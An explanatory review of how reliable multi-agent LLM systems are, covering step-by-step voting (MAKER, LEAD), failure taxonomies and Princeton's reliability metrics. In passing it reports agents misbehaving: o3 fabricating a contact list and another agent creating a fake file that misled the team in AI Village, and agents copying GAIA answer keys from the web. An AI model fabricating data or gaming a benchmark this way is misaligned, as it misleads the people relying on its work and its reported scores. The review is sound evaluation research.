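One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the sample wrong replies that the researchers published, the model had read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk, when disk 2 was on top, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The correct answer eventually won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew extra votes. They found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder for the model than the rest.

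Other results also suggested shared mistakes. If every move had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. These double errors were much more common when the researchers accepted long replies and used a lenient program to repair bad formatting. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of them, and the researchers think it may be essential in long tasks. It had little effect on the average error rate because few replies were that long.

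### Why each agent gets only one step

Voting on single steps scales well because the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total number of votes therefore grows in proportion to s ln s. With p = 0.99, a 95% chance of success requires k = 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion.

The cost rises steeply if each agent handles a batch of m steps. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match on every step in the batch, and the chance that a reply is entirely correct falls to pᵐ. An agent that is right on 99% of steps gets a batch of 1,000 completely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the program has to collect a vast number of replies before any answer gets k votes ahead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a million-step task would cost about 17,000 times as much in batches of 1,000 as in single steps.

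This also explains why having several agents attempt a whole problem and vote on the answer is weaker than MAKER's method. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) proves that, under simple assumptions, the chance that two attempts at a problem agree shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The model was unsure on 72% of the paper's training problems, and its most common answer to those was correct only 69% of the time.

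### What the puzzle made easy

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put a complete strategy in every prompt. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The puzzle is also already divided into steps, and a program can tell whether two replies are identical. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether agents can carry out a known plan for a very long time, and left planning for later work.

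They took a first step in that direction with a smaller experiment on multiplication. Agents proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals and later on the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. No person had to divide the task, although each problem still had exactly one right answer.

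Step-by-step voting showed a more serious weakness on a different puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two equal blocks of pieces swap places along a row. They again supplied the strategy and required a lead of three votes, but they left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious replies. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though the puzzle with 12 on each side takes only 168 moves.

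A few hard moves caused this. In Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move the researchers measured. In the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those moves it tended to give the same wrong answer, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. Discarding suspicious replies might have helped, but Pushkin and Abbé doubt that this would catch the model's confident errors.

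Their own method, LEAD, gives agents more context when the first votes on a move disagree. Each agent then works out the next eight moves instead of one, so a bad move may lead to a contradiction that the agent can notice and fix. The program takes the disputed move from several of these overlapping sequences and repeats the vote. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with 12 pieces and 76% with 13. LEAD would still accept a wrong move if all the first votes agreed on it.

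Voting also has to cover the agent that keeps track of the work. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint for files, through a long series of tool calls, keeping track of the intermediate values while "workers" did the arithmetic. Voting removed almost all the workers' remaining errors, but most of the failed runs happened because the model in charge put values in the wrong place or skipped or repeated steps. MAKER avoids this problem because its agents vote on the new position as well as the move. An orchestrator that manages a long job alone could still make these errors, even if its sub-agents voted.

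### From puzzles to business tasks

The closest attempt to bring the method to ordinary work comes from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits a job into small actions, gives each action to several different models, and groups their answers by meaning, so differently worded replies can count as the same vote. They applied it to financial documents, contracts and the routing of customer-support requests. They calculate that five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority 0.11% of the time.

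They report that adding more agents when a vote is close reduces errors to 3.4 per million, which they call a 14,700-fold improvement. The 14,700 is 5% divided by 3.4 per million. The calculation behind their guarantee assumes that agents err independently, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors rarely coincide. It also assumes that every action has one correct output, which is true of an invoice total but usually not of a reply to an upset customer.

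Grouping answers by meaning also brings back von Neumann's problem of the faulty majority organ, since the program that groups the answers can itself make mistakes. It could put "the contract renews automatically" and "the contract does not renew automatically" in the same group because the sentences are so similar. Adding more voters would not remove the errors this causes.

Repetition is also a problem for actions with lasting effects, such as airline bookings. MAKER's agents avoided this problem because they only proposed moves. Patel and colleagues add safeguards meant to ensure that repeating a tool call doesn't repeat its effect.

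Other work suggests the method is most likely to help in domains with distinct, nameable objects and a fixed set of operations, such as file systems and databases. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), which hands much of a model's work to ordinary software, limits its approach to these domains and makes no such claim for prose style or image generation. Even in suitable domains, people have to write the labels and maintain the software. Agents that debate are a different case from agents that vote separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) excludes open debate from its mathematical model because agents can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

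Voting can make agents worse at checking work. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on finding faults in mathematical solutions. On one measure, majority voting cut the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 76% to 32%, because the model consistently applied the wrong rule. Training the single agent first made voting more useful. Qwen3-14B achieved the best result on locating errors, about 82%, when it was trained for the task and voting was then applied to its answers.

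MAKER disproves the strictest version of the claim that single agents must be reliable first. GPT-4.1-mini could not have made a million correct moves in a row by itself, but a team of GPT-4.1-mini agents did. Each agent was still very good at its own small part. Voting replaced the standard of one error in 20 million steps with a much easier one, that the correct answer be the most likely answer at every step. A model can have high average accuracy and still not meet this standard. If agents were right only 40% of the time on one of the million steps, and always made the same mistake there, a team that needed a three-vote lead to accept an answer (k = 3) would complete the task at most 23% of the time. Raising k to 10 would lower the success rate to less than 2%.

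## The view that the organisation of the team decides

On the third view, how a team is organised matters more than the reliability of any one agent. Organisation here includes choices that MAKER's designers made exactly, such as what each agent would see, what it had to pass on and how the system would settle disagreements. A team can fail even though every member does its part correctly, and the same members might succeed under a better arrangement.

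In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". On this view, reliable members are not sufficient for a reliable team, though they may still be necessary.

### Teams with one owner

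The 2025 report covers teams in which one organisation controls every agent. It describes six ways these teams can fail and gives an invented example of each.

In one example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then places rush orders for materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These three agents do their jobs properly given the number they receive. Someone who thinks single agents must be made reliable first could use the same example, since a forecaster that read charts reliably would have prevented all of this.

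Other examples are harder to blame on one agent. During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. In another example, a retailer's agents learn that demand for old games consoles is about to jump. One orders a huge stock just as another raises prices by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Each decision would have made sense if the other agent had done nothing. Reid and colleagues attribute such failures to agents' weak grasp of what other agents know and will do.

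The remaining three failures are that agents built on the same model share its blind spots, agents in a discussion go along with a confident colleague, and agents with separate targets pursue them in ways that harm the organisation.

Invented examples can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common. Reid and colleagues' 2026 study describes a real failure in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

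A label showing who had created the file, and from what, might have ended the search early. But two agents had to make mistakes before the shared folder could mislead anyone. The 2026 study accepts that the reliability of single agents plays a central part in how often errors cascade. It cites an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that experiment, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

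Many of the remedies in the study concern handoffs. In one of its examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form instead, the boxes for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the missing details. A more careful booking agent would have asked anyway, so either change would have prevented the mistake.

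### Agents that belong to different organisations

Gradient Institute researchers wrote the 2026 study for Australia's industry department, though it carries the branding of the country's AI Safety Institute. Its main addition is to consider agents that interact across organisational boundaries. It distinguishes between teams with one owner, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that interact on the open internet with no common authority.

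Forms are less useful when agents have different owners. Two companies' agents can fill in the same box marked "deadline" or "authorised" and mean different things by it. Neither company can inspect the other's agent or test the two together without permission. If something goes wrong, each company has records of only its own side, and these may not match.

Owners may also want different things. Suppose several sellers in an online marketplace each tell an agent to maximise profit. The agents may watch prices and learn that rivals match every cut and often follow a rise. Prices then settle above the competitive level, even though the agents never message each other. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, and the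 evidence for language-model agents comes from simulations.

Making each pricing agent more dependable would not help the customers, because the agents are already doing what their owners asked. Greater dependability would not help agents that share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service either. Each does its own job best by making as many calls as it needs, and together they use up the allowance long before it resets. These are the clearest cases for the third view, but they involve agents with competing goals. A team that works for one owner on one task has fewer of these conflicts, so the claim that organisation decides the outcome there needs other evidence.

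### What went wrong in 1,600 runs

The most cited evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 1,600 traces, or full records of runs, from seven multi-agent systems. From 150 of the traces, they identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result.

Two of these modes combined in one trace. A supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with the wrong kind of username. The second agent had access to the app's instructions, which required a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up.

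Three people who labelled traces with the list agreed closely. Their kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure comes from only 15 traces. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full set, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.77.

Cemri and colleagues also changed a team called ChatDev without changing its model. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The original version completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. It completed 11 with clearer instructions about each role, and 13 with a new structure in which work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent approved it.

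The researchers conclude that many failures come from how teams are organised, not only from the limits of their members, just as a company of able people can fail because it is badly structured. The ChatDev results fit this conclusion, but a gain of five tasks in 32 is small enough to be due to chance, and even the best version failed on most tasks.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) goes further, attributing 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the model. That figure appears to be the combined share of the first two groups in an earlier version of the taxonomy. The claim holds only if a better agent would have prevented none of the failures filed under "system design" or "misalignment between agents", and the names of the groups can't establish that.

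### Which failures would a reliable agent avoid?

The definitions of the 14 modes allow a more direct test. If every agent in the team always followed its instructions, acted on its own reasoning and made no mistakes with the information it had, some of the failures would disappear. Others could still happen, because the software around the agents or the people who set up the team cause them. The last column of the table sorts the modes in this way, which Cemri and colleagues did not do. The percentages are shares of all the failures they recorded.

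| Failure mode | Share | Would a fully reliable agent avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Yes |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Yes |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | No, if the harness cuts the history |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Only if it has been told when to stop |
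| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3%** | |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Only if the harness didn't cause the restart |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | No, if it can't tell what others need |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
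| Ends the task too early | 6.2% | Only if it knows what remains to be done |
| Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% | Only if checking is someone's job |
| Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Yes |

The modes marked "yes" make up about 67% of the failures. The modes that a reliable agent could clearly still commit make up less than 4%, and the other 29% depend on what the designers told the agents. Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, a rigid workflow can force an agent to repeat a step, and a reliable agent won't ask about a word like "stable" if it has no reason to think the word is ambiguous. Even so, better agents would avoid most of the failures, including more than half of those in the "system design" group.

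Even so, better agents are not necessarily the right remedy. A harness can detect that an agent is repeating itself and stop it, and a second agent can compare an action with the reasoning behind it. The travel booking problem could be fixed in two ways, and so could many of the failures marked "yes". The counts show that unreliable agents were involved in most failures, and the ChatDev experiment suggests that a better design can make up for some of their unreliability.

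The counts are also a rough guide to causes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list on runs with newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Repeated steps, the most common failure in the table, appeared in 71% of that model's failed runs but also in 59% of its successful ones, so much of the repetition may be harmless. Incorrect checking appeared in 66% of the failed runs and only 14% of the successful ones. Excluding repeated steps from the table, the "yes" modes still account for about 61% of the remaining failures. Labels assigned by models are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that different models disagreed about the detailed causes of the same failures.

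A bigger problem is that the traces come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, and agents have improved greatly since. Better agents should have reduced the "yes" failures most. If nine-tenths of those disappeared and nothing else changed, total failures would fall by 61%, and about 83% of those left would be of kinds that depend partly or wholly on design. The third view could therefore become more accurate as agents improve, even if it overstated the role of design in the teams that Cemri and colleagues studied.

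The mix of failures also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is about agents that act for different people and keep their own private records. Its list has no equivalent of lost history, restarted conversations or repeated steps, because these require a shared process. Together they make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. The list has other problems instead, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has an ability it needs.

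### Mistakes that a discussion fails to correct

A newer taxonomy focuses on agents that debate. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 debates on subjects from medicine to finance that ended in a wrong answer. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and 83.4% involved faulty agreement, such as settling on an answer too soon.

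The first figure is less striking than it looks, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the labelling there did not use the final outcome. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents kept a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% and 20% respectively.

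This supports the third view in one respect, since individual slips did not separate good debates from bad ones. It also raises doubt about which parts of a team's organisation matter. When Pitre and colleagues changed one feature at a time, giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Groups with a hierarchy switched answers less often but were not right more often. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. All the agents used open-weight models, some very small, so stronger agents might make better use of roles and hierarchies.

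Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested the effect of team structure with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They arranged agents in five ways, gave every arrangement the same tools and form of prompt, and had them forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. No two arrangements differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed moderate differences, but it does not support the idea that team structure alone has a large effect.

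The two results suggest that the information each agent has may matter more than who reports to whom. They also point to a flaw in many comparisons of team designs. If one team has more documents or longer messages than another, a better score may come from the extra information rather than from how the agents divide the work.

### When every report is true

A team can fall short because its messages leave out information, even if no agent makes a mistake. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) analyse this mathematically in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They assume that the records don't change while the team works and that every report is accurate, which rules out the usual explanations for failure.

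Their opening example is a service centre with twelve appointments to cover and staff for eleven. Each appointment has its own record, which may name an outside provider who could take it. The coordinator needs one such provider but can't see the records at first, so it relies on specialist agents, each of which reads one record and sends back a single yes or no.

The designers can ask the specialists whether a particular provider on the record is available, or whether any provider on it is. A yes to the first question completes the plan at once, but a no reveals nothing about the other providers. If the answer to the second question is yes, the coordinator knows which record to open but not whom to book, while a no rules out the whole record. The answers to both questions are equally short and accurate, but they leave the coordinator with different work.

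To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose each of the twelve records lists 20 providers, each with an independent 1% chance of being available. The coordinator can open records one at a time until it finds an available provider or determines that there is none.

| What the specialists report | Wrong answers if the coordinator can't open records | Average records opened to get the right answer |
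|---|---|---|
| Whether one named provider is available | 80% | 4.6 |
| Whether any provider is available | 86% | 0.9 |

Asking about a named provider is slightly better if the coordinator must answer immediately and much worse if it can go back to the records. A designer who tested the team only on immediate answers would choose the wrong question. Ao and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much extra work this kind of choice can cause.

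Specialists with the same job may also do better if they report different things, even if neither becomes more reliable or sends a longer message. Suppose two providers must attend together and each is free for exactly one of 100 slots, with ten slots a day for ten days. If both specialists report the day and the days match, the coordinator may have to make ten checks to find out whether the times match too. If one reports the day and the other the time, only one slot is still possible, and the coordinator can confirm or rule it out with two checks.

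Ao and colleagues split the risk of a wrong plan into V(H) + e(H), where H is all the information the coordinator has. V(H) is the lowest error rate that any planner could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the extra error from using it badly. A better coordinator, or a critic that reviews the plan against the same reports, can reduce only e(H). To reduce V(H), someone has to change the reports or go back to the records. In the service centre, the 80% and 86% in the table are values of V(H), so even a flawless coordinator would be wrong that often if it couldn't open a record.

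This is the strongest argument that reliable members are not enough, because it needs no assumption about how often agents err. It doesn't show how often real teams run into the limit. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, but a reader of a trace is likely to miss a fact that no agent mentioned. Teams can also avoid the problem by passing on whole records, but this becomes impractical when the records are long or private. Large teams exist partly because one agent can't read everything.

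### Where the three views part

All three views accept that errors accumulate in a chain, that voting removes some errors, and that true messages can leave out important information. They disagree on four questions of fact.

Whether to improve the agents or the team's organisation first depends partly on how reliably agents now do realistic work over repeated attempts. If they still fail unpredictably on ordinary tasks, designers have to spend most of their effort containing those failures, and there is a strong case for improving the agents first. If such failures have become rare, more of the remaining problems come from instructions, handoffs and missing information.

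The plan to build reliable teams from unreliable agents depends on whether different agents make the same mistakes. The usefulness of a checker also depends on this, since a checker that shares the agents' blind spot will approve their mistakes.

How reliable each agent must be depends on whether the team catches more errors than it spreads. MAKER's agents outvoted one another's mistakes, while the agents in AI Village spent days acting on made-up information. Agents in a team that mostly spreads errors must be more reliable than they would need to be alone, but they can be less reliable if the team mostly catches errors.

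Either a better design or a better agent could have saved the travel booking. The design could have included a form with a box for where the traveller lived, or the agent could have asked. A form is simple and works every time, but only for details that someone thought to include. An agent that knows when to ask could also deal with omissions that nobody foresaw, if developers can make it do so reliably.

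## How reliability is measured and how reliable agents are now

Before deciding whether to improve the agents or the team, a developer needs to know how often the agents fail when they repeat realistic work. An ordinary test score can't show this because it comes from one run under fixed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models repeatedly and under altered conditions, and the university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores.

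### Twelve metrics

The researchers looked at how safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and car making, judge their systems, and found the same four concerns under different names. They turned these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
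| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of its usual accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tool names change |
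| | Wording | How much it keeps when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether its confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close its confidence comes to the actual result of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
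| | Harm | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

### The two benchmarks

One set of tasks comes from τ-bench, the simulated airline desk. In one task, a customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no travel insurance. An outside review found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues use only the other 26. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53% of the original 50 tasks and 72% of the verified 26.

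The other benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that most people can answer with some patience and a web browser. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent must give the population, at the latest census, of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It has to work out that the city is Paris, find the figure online and return it in the right form. Other questions come with a spreadsheet or an image, and the hardest need six or more steps. The researchers use 165 GAIA questions, and a program compares each answer with a stored one.

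Princeton researchers found three leaks when they checked their own harness for GAIA. A folder the agent could open contained the correct answer, the names of attached files revealed that the task came from GAIA, and some agents went directly to copies of the answer key on the web. The researchers removed the answers and the revealing file names, and blocked the common sites that host the key. They also fixed faults that had held agents back, including a missing piece of software that had made every task with an Excel file fail. An agent that looks up the answer succeeds every time, so the leaks could have raised consistency as well as accuracy.

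### How the consistency score works

The outcome consistency of one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Four successes (p = 0.8) score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

In the first version of the paper, an agent that succeeded in four of five runs on a task scored zero. The formula divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) and subtracted the answer from 1. But the researchers had calculated the variance with an adjustment meant for estimating a large population's variance from a small sample, which multiplied it by 5/4, to 0.20. The result was 1 − 0.20/0.16 = −0.25, and the program replaced negative scores with zero. The same thing happened on every task with mixed results, so an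 agent that failed once in five runs got the same score as one that failed half the time.

The corrected formula drops the adjustment and divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have. One minus 0.16/0.25 is 0.36.

Five runs per task still make an agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because on some tasks it would get the same result four or five times by luck. The erratic agent described earlier, with an 80% chance of success on each task, would average 0.49 rather than 0.36. The steady agent would still score 1.

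The other consistency metrics compare the runs themselves. Two runs may use the same searches and file edits in a different order, which makes the agent's work harder to audit even if both succeed. To measure consistency in resource use, the researchers divide the spread of the runs' costs by their average and convert the result to a score. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, scored 0.61 on GAIA, so its costs typically varied by about half their average from one run to the next.

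### Robustness, predictability and safety

Each robustness score is a ratio that can't exceed 1. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when they are reworded, it scores 60/80, or 0.75.

For the wording test, GPT-4o rewrites each instruction five times as a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. The Eiffel Tower question becomes something like a request for the population of the capital "w/ eiffel tower". For the environment test, the airline's software might return a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00, or rename "flight_number" as "flightNumber". For the fault test, the researchers make some tool calls time out or return an error.

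To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared error is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. For example, an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help identify which tasks it failed.

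For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a failure to check the customer's identity. It also grades how serious each violation is. The safety score is:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

On τ-bench, Princeton recorded rule violations by GPT-5.5 in 6.4% of conversations, or about one in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.6. That gives a safety score of 0.96, which sounds excellent despite how often the agent broke a rule.

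The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score and treat it as a separate requirement, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm.

### Current scores

These are the scores for seven of the 15 models, in order of release.

| Model | Released | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: outcome consistency | GAIA: overall reliability | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: outcome consistency | τ-bench: overall reliability |
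|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 13% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 21% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 53% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 72% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 47% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 59% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 82% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 79% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
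| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 81% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper's main finding is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability. GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools and a written policy, than on GAIA, where it has to navigate the open web.

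The two scales are hard to compare, however. Accuracy started near the bottom, with Claude 3 Haiku at 13% and 21%, while the same model's reliability started at about 0.7, which is too high to quadruple.

The consistency score also doesn't change when an agent goes from failing a task every time to solving it every time. The agent's chance of solving the same task twice in a row does change. That chance equals the success rate minus half the rate at which two runs end differently, and the second rate can be calculated from the consistency score. By this calculation, the chance of two successes on a GAIA task rose from roughly 20% with GPT-5.2 to roughly 50% with GPT-5.5. That is a large gain for users who need a task done correctly every time, even though GPT-5.5 was about as erratic as GPT-5.2. Two runs of GPT-5.5 on the same question still ended differently about a quarter of the time.

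Most models score close to 1 for coping with tool failures. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, at 0.62, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. But the test was mild. The researchers disrupted 20% of calls, and in their outline of the code, the software retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the code follows that outline, a fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The near-perfect scores therefore show that agents can handle an occasional error message, but not that they could work through an outage.

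Agents have more trouble with reworded questions. According to Princeton, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA fell from 47% to about 32%, or 69% of the original, when the questions were typed carelessly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 76% to about 66%. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy on GAIA and all of it on τ-bench. Some of the loss may have occurred because a few rewordings changed the question. GPT-4o wrote them, and an automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short rewordings.

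Sensitivity to wording matters more in a multi-agent system than for one agent with one user. An orchestrator writes new instructions each time it delegates, so a sub-agent may get the same job in different words on each run. A sub-agent that depends on particular phrasing would be less consistent in the system than on its own.

Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, had an outcome consistency of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for 2.5 Pro. The two tied on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks, though it is three months newer. When the measure also includes the consistency of the runs' paths and costs, Pro is slightly ahead in three of these four comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. The consistency of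 smaller models helps designs like MAKER, which run a small model many times.

Models have become better calibrated, the Claude models most of all. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench, barely better than guessing. A team of agents or a human reviewer using this model's confidence to decide which answers to recheck would be choosing almost at random.

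These results don't cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it updated the tracker, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. The scores also don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 came out only four months after GPT-5.2, so the accuracy figures are too low for current agents. It is harder to guess whether the newer models are also more consistent, because consistency has not improved in line with accuracy so far.

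### Objections to the scores

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base for their findings. One of the benchmarks has only 26 tasks, and they used a single harness for each. Neither benchmark includes a job that lasts for days or involves a team.

Many of the differences in the table are meaningless because there were so few tasks. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published τ-bench scores fit three. Accuracy for all seven models in the table is a multiple of 1/78, as it would be with 26 tasks run three times each, and the consistency scores also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 in Princeton's results on six, and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A difference of one task accounts for the whole gap between 0.79 and 0.83. The top three accuracy scores,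 from 79% to 82%, correspond to 62, 63 and 64 successes out of 78.

By the same counts, GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 of the tasks on all three runs, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. That is a larger improvement than the consistency scores suggest, though still on very few tasks.

A second objection is that an agent that failed every task would score 1 for outcome consistency. If it also admitted each failure, it would score 1 for predictability. Claude 3 Haiku comes close to consistent failure on τ-bench, where it solved about a fifth of the tasks and broke a rule in 64% of conversations. Princeton gives it an outcome consistency of 0.76 on that benchmark. On GAIA, Princeton found that Haiku's outcome consistency was as high as that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved six times as many tasks.

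Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics this way to separate how dependable an agent is from how much it can do. That is reasonable as long as people read the consistency score together with the accuracy. A developer who wants one number would do better with pass^k, which is high only for agents that succeed repeatedly.

The measures also don't fully separate reliability from accuracy. If an agent solves a share a of its tasks and always reports a confidence of a, its Brier score is 1 − a(1 − a). That is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%, so the agent is rated more predictable when it succeeds more, even if it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, and it would have scored 0.84 if it had given the same confidence of 79% every time. Part of the rise in overall reliability therefore reflects higher accuracy.

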